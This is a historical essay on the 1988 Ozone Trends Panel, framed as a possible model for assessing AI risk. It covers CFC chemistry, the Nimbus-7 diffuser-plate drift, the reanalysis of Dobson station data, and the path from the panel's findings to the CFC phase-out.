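# The 1988 Ozone Trends Panel as a Model for Assessing AI Risk

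## The ozone dispute before the panel, 1974 to 1986

The Ozone Trends Panel was an international group of more than 100 scientists, led by NASA and chaired by Robert Watson, that re-examined the world's ozone measurements between October 1986 and March 1988. Its members had to establish whether the ozone layer was thinning over the whole globe and, if so, whether industrial chemicals could explain the change. Whether a similar body could do the same for disputes about AI risk depends on what the panel did and on the kind of dispute it inherited. The ozone dispute began in 1974 with a chemical prediction, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

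### Ozone and chlorine

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. It forms high in the atmosphere when ultraviolet sunlight splits ordinary two-atom oxygen and the loose atoms attach to other oxygen molecules. About 90% of it lies between 10 and 50 km up, mostly in the stratosphere. On average, only three in every ten million molecules in the atmosphere are ozone, according to Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*. Ozone still blocks almost all sunlight with wavelengths shorter than 290 nanometres, and part of the band just above it, UV-B. The UV-B that gets through causes skin cancer and damages plants, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer and more plant damage.

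Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are industrial gases that chemists first made in 1928 as refrigerator coolants. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents, largely because they react with almost nothing, and demand grew by about 10% a year from 1950 to 1975. In 1971 James Lovelock found one of them in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica, in quantities that roughly matched everything industry had ever produced. In 1973 F. Sherwood Rowland, who wrote the 2006 review and was therefore describing events he took part in, and his colleague Mario Molina, at the University of California, Irvine, began investigating where the gas would end up. They found that none of the usual processes would remove it from the lower atmosphere. Sunlight there does not break CFCs apart, rain does not dissolve them, and the hydroxyl radical, which oxidises most trace gases,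 does not react with them. The gas would instead drift slowly up to about 30 km, above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom.

The free chlorine atom then enters a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the two lines cancels out the chlorine. One ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom have become two ordinary oxygen molecules, and the chlorine atom can react again. Occasionally it reacts with methane instead and is locked in hydrogen chloride. Rowland puts the odds at about a thousand to one in favour of ozone, so the atom destroys roughly 1,000 ozone molecules before this happens. Hydroxyl later releases the chlorine, which starts destroying ozone again, and in total one atom destroys around 100,000 ozone molecules.

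Molina and Rowland published the hypothesis in *Nature* in 1974. They calculated that the two main CFCs would last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere, and that emissions at the 1972 rate would eventually remove 10% or more of the ozone layer. Because CFCs from decades of emissions were still rising into the stratosphere, any loss would keep growing after emissions stopped. A government that waited for proof in the ozone record was therefore accepting further damage.

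The two chemists called for a worldwide ban. Manufacturers fought back with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and one trade magazine suggested that the pair were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The United States still banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries, including Canada and Sweden, did the same. Rowland estimated that these bans covered about a third of world CFC use.

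### A decade of competing assessments

Measurements soon confirmed part of the hypothesis. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect stratospheric air and found that CFC concentrations fell with height almost exactly as Molina and Rowland had calculated, which showed that the gases reached the stratosphere and broke up there. Predicting how much ozone would be lost was much harder, because it depended on computer models and on dozens of laboratory reaction rates that chemists kept revising.

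The US National Research Council accordingly raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from 7.5% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, while a British government report said that the state of understanding made such figures of doubtful significance, as *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported. When a British MP asked whether the government's advisers would now reconsider, the minister replied in writing that the British and American reports drew on a similar body of evidence and agreed reasonably well on the likely loss (Hansard, 1979). They differed in how much confidence to place in the estimates. Such a disagreement is harder to resolve than one about facts, because more of the same evidence need not end it, and it left each government free to rely on the report that suited its policy.

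Several other bodies also published reports. A committee of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) wrote a summary each year after a one-week meeting, the European Commission produced a report in 1981, and in 1982 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued a longer study with over 100 participants. UNEP's *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (1981) called detecting a long-term change in ozone itself the "ultimate test" of the theory. Claims to have detected such a change had begun to appear. Three years after the American aerosol ban, Donald Heath, a physicist at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, reported what Time's *Exploring the ozone loss* called "actual evidence". A 1982 US Academy report also concluded that ozone had declined between 35 and 40 km, where the chlorine cycle should work best, but it found no sign of a fall in total ozone.

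WMO's 1986 assessment brought these separate efforts together. Seven bodies sponsored it: NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, the West German research ministry, WMO, UNEP and the European Commission. NASA coordinated the work. The assessment's *Introduction and Science Summary*, by Watson, Brasseur and colleagues, describes how some 150 scientists from eleven countries drafted it in more than 30 small workshops, and how reviewers then went through the chapters at a week-long meeting in Switzerland in July 1985.

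The forecast remained uncertain even after scientists pooled their expertise. If CFC releases continued at the 1980 rate, the simpler models gave an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 8% and the more elaborate ones about 9%, with larger losses towards the poles. When modellers ran one calculation across the full range of uncertainty in the reaction rates, they got a loss of 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Adding the expected rise in carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, at a somewhat lower rate of CFC release, gave anything from a loss of 3.5% to a gain of 0.1%, so it was not certain that ozone would fall at all. But governments now had a single account of the uncertainty, which scientists from all the main countries had agreed to.

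The ultimate test was the ground station record, which showed practically no trend in total column ozone (all the ozone in a vertical column of air from the ground to the top of the atmosphere). *Ozone and Temperature Trends*, a chapter by Labitzke, Miller and colleagues, gave the worldwide trend for 1970 to 1983 as −0.003% per decade, plus or minus 1.12.

### The two reports of 1985

Two claims of actual ozone losses appeared while that assessment was in preparation. They are easy to confuse but turned out to deserve very different treatment.

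The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay, at 75.5° south, since the late 1950s. Springtime values began dropping in the late 1970s, and October averages fell from 300 to 320 Dobson units in the 1960s (the world average is about 300) to below 200 by 1984. Jonathan Shanklin, who was working through a backlog of the station's data, had expected to show that nothing had changed, so that Concorde could keep flying and people could keep their spray cans, he recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) pointed out that the standard models predicted only small changes for at least another decade, and that people often treated those models, which described conditions at 30° north, as valid for the whole globe.

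There is some disagreement about how far the three went in blaming CFCs. Andersen and colleagues think the paper and the talks that followed went beyond the evidence, because the cause had not yet been proved. The paper's abstract is more careful. It says that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed and that possible chemical causes "must be considered", and it suggests that extreme cold might make Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine, which "could account" for the loss. Other researchers preferred shifting winds as the explanation, and the cause remained unsettled until after the expeditions of 1986 and 1987. The loss itself was never in much doubt. NASA's satellite data showed the same springtime minimum across the whole south polar region, and Labitzke and colleagues added this to the joint assessment, remarking that some mechanism was at work that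 models generally left out.

The other claim, based on satellite data, was that total column ozone had fallen worldwide by about 1% a year since 1979, and ozone near 50 km altitude by about 3% a year. The data came from two instruments that NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had carried since October 1978, SBUV (Solar Backscatter Ultraviolet) and TOMS (Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer). Both infer ozone from the ultraviolet sunlight that the Earth's atmosphere scatters back to space. The *Introduction* to the panel's report, by Watson, Albritton and colleagues, dates this claim to 1985, like the Antarctic one, but the report's chapter on ozone at different heights gives 1986 as the date of the reinterpretation of SBUV data that the claim relied on.

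A fall of 1% a year from 1979 to 1985 comes to about 6%, the total loss that the simpler models in the joint assessment predicted CFCs would cause after many decades. The pattern also differed from the predictions. *Trends in Ozone Profile Measurements*, by Johnston, Aikin and colleagues, reports that the losses measured by satellite peaked at 50 km, whereas the models put the peak at 40 km, and that losses over the tropics reached 20 to 25%, about twice the prediction. Either chlorine was not behaving as the theory required, something else was destroying ozone, or the instrument was wrong.

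The ground network gave a reason to suspect the satellite instruments. Most of its stations used the Dobson instrument, which compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs fairly strongly and one that it barely absorbs. The more ozone there is overhead, the weaker the first is relative to the second. Rowland, Angell and colleagues describe the method in *Trends in Total Column Ozone Measurements*, along with the world standard instrument against which operators could check the others. Nobody could bring the Nimbus-7 satellite back for such a check. By the mid-1980s the Dobson stations showed a significant global fall in ozone since 1979, but a smaller one than the satellite showed. Both systems were measuring the same quantity over the same years, so at least one of them had drifted. The panel later traced the satellite's larger decline to an ageing part that its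 two ozone instruments shared.

Still, the stations were poorly suited to settling the dispute, because they were thinly and unevenly spread. For ozone near 50 km they had only the Umkehr method, in which an observer takes Dobson readings while the sun is low and works out the ozone at different heights. Pittock, in *Detection of Trends in the Vertical Distribution of Ozone*, counted about 18 stations that did this regularly, three of them in the southern hemisphere. Volcanic dust disturbs Umkehr readings, and El Chichón in Mexico had erupted in April 1982, in the middle of the disputed period. Solar activity also declined from a maximum to a minimum over roughly the same years, and Labitzke and colleagues estimated that this alone changes total ozone by about 1%. Any trend measured from 1979 would therefore include a natural decline.

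The usual analysis of the station data may also have obscured a loss. In 1986 Rowland and Neil Harris analyzed each calendar month separately in the long record from Arosa, Switzerland. For several autumn and winter months, they found less ozone after 1970 than in the previous four decades. Rowland explains that earlier statisticians had assumed any loss would be the same all year and had given most weight to summer, when ozone varies least. By late 1986, scientists had reason to think that the satellite data overstated the loss and the standard ground analyses understated it, but they had no agreed way to determine the true figure.

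### What the treaties required

Twenty-one nations adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, while the science was still in dispute and two months before the Antarctic paper came out. The convention committed them to cooperate on research, observation and information exchange, and to adopt policies on activities that might alter the ozone layer, but it set no limits on any chemical. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect ozone. It also specified that measures under it should be based on relevant scientific and technical considerations, which Watson and colleagues gave as a reason for producing the joint assessment.

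The limits came with the Montreal Protocol, which 24 nations and the European Commission signed on 16 September 1987. It covered CFCs and halons, the bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. CFC production was to fall in steps, ending with a 50% cut for the twelve months from 1 July 1998. Andersen and colleagues call these controls "meagre", and they were well short of the ban that Molina and Rowland had wanted thirteen years earlier. But the signatories also agreed to revisit the terms periodically. Both treaties required regulatory decisions to follow the scientific understanding of the problem, and the NOAA Aeronomy Laboratory notes that the Protocol called for scientists to update governments at intervals. New assessments would therefore have a regular way to inform changes to the treaty, which the parties used from 1990 on.

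The Protocol's original 50% cut cannot be credited to the panel's findings, because governments signed the Protocol eleven months after the panel began and six months before it reported. At the time, they had model forecasts with wide error bars and firm evidence that CFCs were building up in the air. The cause of the Antarctic loss was still in dispute, and the global trend might have been an artefact.

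### The panel's mandate

The doubtful claim, based on the SBUV satellite data, did more to bring about the panel than the solid one did. In the summer of 1986, a member of the NASA team that processed the data presented the SBUV results to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The results suggested that ozone was disappearing two or three times faster than the models predicted, and in a different part of the stratosphere. Members of Congress wanted to know why, if this was true. Johnston and colleagues describe the panel as a direct response to that request.

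NASA set up the panel in October 1986 with NOAA, the FAA, WMO and UNEP as co-sponsors. All five had also backed the joint assessment, which Watson had worked on too. *NASA, other agencies, give high priority to detection of global trends*, a 1987 notice in an air-pollution journal, lists members from federal agencies, research institutions, universities and private industry.

The panel's question was narrow by the standards of the earlier reports. Watson and colleagues described it as whether "carefully re-evaluated ground-based and satellite data would support these findings", meaning those of the two 1985 reports. The panel also had to consider attribution, which concerns what caused a change rather than whether one occurred. It had to ask whether known natural influences and human activities would account for whatever the data showed. The members first met at Goddard in mid-December 1986,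 and the organisers hoped to have the panel's findings by the end of 1987.

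## How the panel reanalysed the record and what it found

Earlier ozone assessments had mostly gathered and weighed published results, but the panel went back to the measurements. Watson and colleagues wrote that it had critically reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data, both for total column ozone and for ozone at different heights. The panel applied one error analysis to all the data sets on ozone at different heights, so that readers could compare the uncertainties of satellite and ground measurements. It then ran new model calculations to compare with the corrected data.

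A review of the literature would probably have missed the main problem, which was the stability of the TOMS instrument. *Global Trends in Total Ozone*, published in *Science* in 1988, found worldwide losses in TOMS data for 1979 to 1986 and put them at about twice the estimated uncertainty. Reviewers could have checked the reasoning of such a paper without detecting any drift in the instrument.

### The diffuser plate

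SBUV and TOMS each took two kinds of reading, one of ultraviolet light coming up from the Earth and one of light coming directly from the Sun. The ratio of the two, the albedo, gives the amount of ozone, because more ozone means that less light returns at the wavelengths ozone absorbs. The same optics made both readings, so any loss of sensitivity should have cancelled out. The one exception was the diffuser plate, a piece of ground aluminium that swung into view for the solar reading and dimmed the sunlight to a brightness comparable with the Earth's. Gille, Feldman and colleagues, in *Spacecraft Instrument Calibration and Stability*, expressed the problem in equations that amount to this:

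measured sunlight = F × D × S

measured Earth light = I × S

albedo = I ÷ F = (measured Earth light ÷ measured sunlight) × D

F is the true sunlight, I the true light from the Earth, S the instrument's sensitivity and D the plate's reflectivity, with S and D relative to their values before launch. S cancels but D remains, so if analysts assume the plate is brighter than it really is, the albedo comes out too high and the ozone estimate too low. If that error grows every year, steady ozone will appear to decline.

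The designers had known that plates age. On an earlier satellite, Nimbus-4, the plate was always exposed to space and darkened quickly, so on Nimbus-7 operators kept it inside the instrument and usually deployed it once a day. But vapours from a spacecraft's own materials settle on its optics, and ultraviolet light turns them into a lasting film. Over eight years the instrument's response to sunlight fell by about half at the shortest wavelengths. It fell fastest in four periods when operators deployed the plate on all 14 orbits each day, which suggested that the plate caused much of the loss. Nobody could say how much, because the satellite could not measure the plate's reflectivity in orbit.

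NASA's data processors had used a formula to divide the loss between the plate and the rest of the instrument. Gille and colleagues tried three other ways of dividing it, using the same readings. For the highest layer of the mid-latitude stratosphere, near 50 km, NASA's formula gave an ozone loss of 25% between 1978 and 1986. A model that assumed less plate damage gave a loss of 30%, and two that assumed more damage gave gains of 3% and 6%. Gille and colleagues concluded that ozone might not have changed at all.

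TOMS could not provide an independent check on SBUV. It viewed the Sun off the same plate, and its data processing used SBUV's plate correction, so the two instruments were bound to show similar trends. A newer instrument, SBUV-2, had been collecting data since 1985 and might have provided a check, but NOAA had not yet processed the data into a usable form. Gille and colleagues also complained that much of the documentation for SBUV was unpublished and hard to get.

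### Repairing the ground record

The panel therefore needed a standard independent of the satellite. The Dobson network was the obvious candidate, but its published data had faults too. When a station recalibrated its instrument, its earlier figures in the international archive often went uncorrected, which left false jumps in the record. Rowland and colleagues used the stations' own records to remove these jumps. They had time to correct only the monthly averages, so they called the result "provisionally revised" and urged the stations to correct each day's readings.

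To find jumps that nobody had recorded, the panel compared stations with their neighbours, with air temperatures in the lower stratosphere, and with TOMS readings taken as the satellite passed overhead. The panel later used the stations to correct TOMS, but TOMS could still reveal a sudden jump at one station because the satellite record was smooth. The satellite's slow drift showed up when the panel compared it with all the stations together.

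In *Neil Harris*, an oral history recorded by Brysse (2009), Harris, who was then Rowland's doctoral student, described how the panel came to trust the ground data over the satellite data. Walter Komhyr of NOAA had looked after the network's standard Dobson instrument since the early 1960s. NASA's scientists came to the first chapter meeting expecting their satellite data to hold up, but Komhyr's account of his calibrations worried them enough to go back and run careful tests. At a later meeting he spent about an hour explaining his method, and the group tried to find a flaw but couldn't. By then Richard McPeters of NASA had traced the satellite's drift to the plate. Harris was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier and was unsure which meeting was which, but the chapter supports his main point that TOMS had drifted against both the network and Komhyr's standard.

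Rowland and colleagues then adjusted the TOMS data to follow the Dobson readings over time. They measured the satellite's average drift relative to the Dobson readings as it passed over 41 stations and removed it from the whole data set, which raised the 1987 values by about 3%. This combined the long-term stability of the ground network with the satellite's coverage of places with no stations. A 1991 follow-up, *Long-term changes in the total ozone mapping spectrometer*, compared TOMS with the standard instrument over eight summers in Hawaii. The satellite's readings had fallen by 3% relative to the standard by 1986 and by almost 7% by 1989, and the diffuser plate was again the most likely reason.

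### What remained of the satellite claim

The original claim of about 1% a year implied that total column ozone fell by roughly 7% between October 1978 and October 1985. After normalisation, the fall between 53°S and 53°N was 2 to 3%. Solar activity also declined over this period. Ultraviolet light makes ozone, so models predicted that the decline alone would lower ozone by 0.7 to 2%. Subtracting the solar effect leaves a loss of between zero and 2.3%.

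Two more years of data did not strengthen the case for a steady decline. The total fall to November 1987 was 2.5%, almost the same as the 2.6% that Rowland and colleagues calculated for the first seven years. They thought this was consistent with the sun having caused part of the decline, but warned against reading much into a change smaller than the uncertainty.

The panel found less support for the claim of a 3% annual loss near 50 km. Another pair of satellite instruments, SAGE-I and SAGE-II, measured sunlight through the atmosphere at sunset and compared it with sunlight from above the atmosphere in the same observation, so they were self-calibrating and needed no diffuser plate. They showed an average loss of 3%, at its largest near 40 km, where the chlorine theory predicted it. The ground-based Umkehr method gave 9% at the same height, and the two figures agreed within their errors.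 Models that combined the weaker Sun with the build-up of trace gases predicted 5 to 12% there.

The panel also checked the satellite claims against temperature records. Ozone warms the upper stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so a loss of 20% or more should have cooled it sharply. The air between 45 and 55 km had cooled by about 1.7°C since 1979, which Watson and colleagues judged consistent with an ozone loss of less than 10%. Much of this argument came from Stephen Fels of NOAA. His colleague Jerry Mahlman wrote in a dedication to Fels in WMO's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* that the conclusions would have been "far less robust" without it. Watson and colleagues rejected both satellite claims and blamed "unjustified and incorrect assumptions" about the plate.

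### The winter losses

The panel's most important new result came from ground-based measurements. Harris had begun by comparing monthly averages at Arosa before and after 1970. He then spent a day in a library in La Jolla, California, copying monthly figures for other stations, including Bismarck in North Dakota and Edmonton in Canada. They showed a similar pattern, with most of the loss in winter. Comparing averages could not show whether this was due to chance, and winter readings are less reliable because the Sun is low, so Harris needed a proper statistical model and better data. He found the data through the panel, where Rumen Bojkov, of Canada's Atmospheric Environment Service, was already correcting the station records.

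The model used data from 1965 to 1986 and gave each calendar month its own straight-line ozone trend starting in 1970. It also included the 11-year solar cycle, represented by sunspot numbers, and the quasi-biennial oscillation (QBO), a roughly two-year cycle in which winds in the equatorial stratosphere switch from easterly to westerly and back. Ozone far from the equator varies with these winds, and north of 40°N it was low when the winds over Singapore were westerly. About ten QBO cycles fit into the period, so including the QBO made almost no difference to the trend.

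Rowland and colleagues combined the stations into three bands of latitude. Their results, in Dobson units a year with one standard error, show why earlier analysts had missed the loss:

| Latitude | February trend | July trend | Average of the 12 monthly trends | Single trend for the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–64°N | −1.79 ± 0.71 | 0.00 ± 0.22 | −0.55 | −0.14 ± 0.13 |
| 40–52°N | −1.18 ± 0.51 | −0.43 ± 0.20 | −0.63 | −0.47 ± 0.13 |
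| 30–39°N | −0.25 ± 0.37 | −0.23 ± 0.18 | −0.32 | −0.16 ± 0.11 |

In the northernmost band, ozone in February fell by about 30 units over 17 years, while ozone in July did not change. A single year-round trend, weighted towards summer as in the earlier analyses, is barely larger than its error. Anyone using that method would have reported little or no loss in the band with the steepest February decline. Harris thought analysts would probably have detected the decline some years earlier if they had looked at the seasons separately.

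Year-round losses from 1969 to 1986 were 1.7%, 3.0% and 2.3% in the three latitude bands, from south to north, each with a standard error of less than one percentage point. The panel's headline figure of 1.7 to 3.0% for 30 to 64°N is therefore the range across the bands, not a margin of error. For December to March, the losses ranged from 2.3 to 6.2%.

These figures depend somewhat on where the record starts. Ozone was low in the early 1960s, possibly because atmospheric nuclear tests had destroyed some of it. When Rowland and colleagues started in 1957 and added a term for the tests, the average loss shrank in every band, most in the southernmost, although the February losses north of 40°N hardly changed. They also thought their treatment of the QBO was too simple. Ozone was low in 1983 and 1985, near the end of the record, when the QBO would have lowered it anyway. 1983 also followed the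 El Chichón eruption and coincided with a strong El Niño.

The pattern also varied from place to place. Sapporo in Japan lost ozone in December and March but not in January or February, and stations in European Russia and Siberia, which used a different instrument, showed little loss in midwinter. There were too few good Dobson records to draw conclusions about the tropics or the southern hemisphere outside Antarctica. The evidence for a loss was strongest for northern middle latitudes in winter, and the global estimate was less certain because it depended on the repaired satellite data.

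### Two attributions

Models that included the build-up of CFCs and other trace gases predicted ozone losses between 30 and 60°N of 0.5 to 1.0% in summer and 0.8 to 2.0% in winter from 1969 to 1986. The smallest measured winter loss was 2.3%, larger than the highest winter prediction. Watson and colleagues called the models "broadly consistent" with the observations apart from this winter difference. They wrote that the observed changes "may be due wholly, or in part" to the increase in trace gases, primarily CFCs.

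The panel was much firmer about Antarctica. It judged that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that chlorine from human sources was "primarily responsible" for the ozone loss inside the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates Antarctic air in winter. In its global statement, the panel named only a possible cause, and the words "in part" set no minimum on that cause's share of the loss.

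The panel found a loss of ozone in the northern hemisphere, judged that CFCs could account for some or all of it, and said that the models did not fully match the observed loss. It therefore did not prove, as people often say it did, that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer worldwide. Even Brysse, a historian who had read the report, suggested to Harris that the chapter on total ozone attributed the trend to CFCs. Harris doubted that the chapter had made a strong connection to chlorine, since the work was about the trend itself, and recalled that his own explanation of the cause at the time was rather hand-waving.

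The difference in confidence came largely from an expedition made while the panel was at work. In the spring of 1987, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine or shifting winds had caused the Antarctic loss. *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic* (Zurer, 1988), an article in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, reported that two research aircraft in the NASA-led expedition flew 25 missions over Antarctica that August and September. One of them, an ER-2, flew from Punta Arenas, Chile, into the ozone hole. It carried an instrument that James Anderson and William Brune had built at Harvard to measure chlorine monoxide (ClO), the molecule that chlorine forms when it destroys ozone. Two other instruments measured ozone at the same time.

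Inside the hole, chlorine monoxide reached about 500 times its normal level. Air coming out of the polar night still had nearly all its ozone, but within three weeks of the Sun's return, ozone had dropped exactly where chlorine monoxide was high. Wind alone could not readily explain that match.

The chemistry depends on clouds. Air trapped in the vortex falls below −90°C, cold enough for clouds to form even in the very dry stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is normally locked up in two fairly inert gases, chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride, which react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles:

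ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles. This removes nitrogen compounds that would otherwise tie the chlorine up again. When the Sun returns, it splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, which attack ozone and become chlorine monoxide. Two of these molecules then join, and sunlight breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → Cl + ClOO

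ClOO → Cl + O₂

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

Overall, the cycle turns two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen. Unlike the cycle that Molina and Rowland described in 1974, this one needs no free oxygen atoms. Mario Molina and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had proposed it, and by 1988 researchers thought it accounted for about 80% of the Antarctic loss. Winds still mattered because they create the cold, isolated air in which the clouds form.

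According to Zurer, an expedition in 1986 had already collected the key data, but many sceptics changed their minds only after the flights. Nobody had comparable evidence for the middle latitudes. In February 1988 the ER-2 found raised chlorine monoxide over northern Canada, but at about a twentieth of the Antarctic maximum.

### Members, industry and critics

Harris recalled that the organisers probably chose a chair for each chapter, who then recruited a team. This brought together people who had disagreed in public. Rowland, who had campaigned against CFCs for over a decade, chaired the chapter on total ozone. Mahlman and Fels had suggested in 1986 that changes in air circulation might explain the Antarctic loss. They worked on the report with Susan Solomon of NOAA and Michael McElroy of Harvard, who had proposed chemical explanations.

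The panel also included an atmospheric scientist from industry, Mack McFarland of DuPont, a leading manufacturer of CFCs. He was at DuPont in May 1988, according to Zurer's article. McFarland served on Rowland's chapter team, which found the winter losses, and Harris remembered him as one of the two people best at asking questions that moved an argument forward. An industry body, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study, later helped to publish the full report. That help can hardly have shaped the main findings, because the panel had already announced them.

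The panel released its executive summary on 15 March 1988, according to a NASA report to Congress. Longer summaries of the chapters followed in August. The full two-volume report has 1988 in its title, but it was still in preparation in October 1989, 19 months after the executive summary. In the meantime, outsiders had the conclusions without the full account of how the panel had corrected each station's data. Harris never published his trend analysis, one of the main supports for those conclusions, outside his thesis and the report. He told Brysse that later assessments would not have accepted it because they had stricter rules on publication.

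The objections Zurer heard at a scientific workshop in Colorado in May 1988 were about the data, though the delay made them harder to answer. Wayne Evans, from the same Canadian agency as Bojkov, called the changes to the Dobson data "politically unacceptable and scientifically unacceptable" and suggested that they could amount to fudging. The panel had discarded data from some stations and corrected data from others after the fact. It argued that the corrections followed recorded calibrations and that leaving known errors in the data would have been worse. Most of the atmospheric scientists at the workshop accepted the work as sound.

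The CFC manufacturers reserved judgement. "Industry silence doesn't mean we agree with the ozone trends panel," said Robert Orfeo of Allied-Signal, who chaired a research programme funded by 19 producers. By the time of the workshop, well over a year before the full report was ready, his group had obtained the raw data and begun its own evaluation.

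## From the panel's findings to a CFC phase-out, 1988 to 1992

On 14 March 1988 the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*. The panel released its findings a day later, so they can hardly have influenced the vote. Over the next four years, governments replaced the treaty's 50% cut in CFCs with a complete end to production, and the panel may have helped cause that change. A manufacturer made the first big shift nine days after the panel reported.

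### DuPont's reversal

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. *Du Pont*, a paper hostile to the company, quotes a New York Times advertisement of 30 June 1975 in which DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. The pledge did not specify who would judge the evidence or how large the danger had to be.

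In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFC emissions. In a position statement, it still defended its past opposition to regulation, partly on the ground that measurements showed "no persistent change" in total global ozone over 20 years, an argument the panel would soon undermine.

Three senators wrote to DuPont in February 1988 to ask it to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. They included Robert Stafford, a Vermont Republican who had instigated the letter, and Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He stood by the old pledge but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", and that there was no way to measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

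On 24 March, twenty days after that letter, DuPont called for a total phase-out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988), the company attributed its change of mind to recent findings on global ozone loss, and officials tied it to the panel's report. DuPont denied that the senators' letter had played any part, but its representatives visited several senators that day to explain the new policy. They did not visit Stafford.

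*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes DuPont's internal response. Mack McFarland, the DuPont scientist on the panel, worked with Joseph Steed, the environmental manager of the division that made Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs. As soon as the findings were public, the two recommended that the company curtail CFC production, and senior management agreed in less than a week. McFarland had worked on the chapter about total ozone, so he presumably knew of the winter losses before Heckert wrote to the senators, but it is not clear whether Heckert also knew.

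DuPont at first set no date for its CFC phase-out. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, then committed the company to completing it by the turn of the century and urged governments to start the Protocol's review process immediately (Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*). The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that by August two more American producers, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, had announced that they too would leave the CFC business. As recently as May, Allied-Signal's Robert Orfeo had been reserving judgement on the panel's work.

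### From The Hague to Copenhagen

The US government took longer to change its policy. When Ronald Reagan signed the ratification on 5 April, he mentioned data from "the last few weeks" and promised to give its analysis the highest priority (Reagan Library, 1988). In August the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued domestic rules that only matched the treaty's 50% cut. In September the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, said for the first time that countries must go beyond the treaty and phase out CFCs. He cited the panel's finding that ozone losses were larger than models had predicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

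Changing the treaty required a formal review under Article 6 of the Protocol. From 1990, and at least every four years thereafter, the parties had to reassess their controls using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each reassessment, they had to convene panels of experts, who had a year to report. The experts reported their findings and the parties negotiated the controls, an arrangement that UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) describes as separating assessment from political decisions.

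UNEP set up four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, before the treaty was in force. It did so at a meeting in The Hague on 17 and 18 October 1988, attended by about 70 scientists. Andersen and colleagues write that Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, had the panels publish their findings without political censorship. He also wanted industry and military experts on the technology panel, especially from organisations that had already pledged to give up the chemicals. These experts knew which substitutes worked, and their employers had less reason than others to exaggerate the difficulty of switching.

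Watson, who had chaired the Ozone Trends Panel, led the science review with Daniel Albritton of NOAA. Scientists from 25 countries wrote or reviewed the draft in the first half of 1989, and 43 of them reviewed it at a meeting in Switzerland that July. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) supported the panel's finding of a winter decline in the northern hemisphere. Using two more years of data, it put the loss between 30 and 64°N at 3 to 5% from 1969 to 1988 and concluded that known natural processes could not explain it. This was firmer than the panel's wording on the cause, but the assessment still gave no figure for the share due to CFCs. Rowland, Bojkov and McFarland were among the contributors, so it was not a fully independent check on the panel's work. Its chapter on how much the CFC substitutes would harm ozone and warm the climate drew on a study by more than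 50 scientists, sponsored by 15 CFC producers.

The main political commitments came before this assessment was ready. In early March 1989, the European Community decided to end the use of the five CFCs in the treaty by 2000. A day later, President George Bush announced the same goal for the United States, provided that safe substitutes were available. These dates come from Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), a study of how companies influenced the treaty. The parties held their first meeting in Helsinki that May, endorsed the four assessment panels, and issued a non-binding declaration that prepared for a revision of the treaty.

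The parties to the Montreal Protocol revised it in London in June 1990. The European Community had proposed ending CFC use by 1997, but the parties chose 2000, the date the United States and Japan preferred. The London amendment also added more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, to the list of controlled chemicals, and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The parties set only a voluntary end date of 2040, or 2020 if possible, for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that contain some chlorine but do less damage to ozone.

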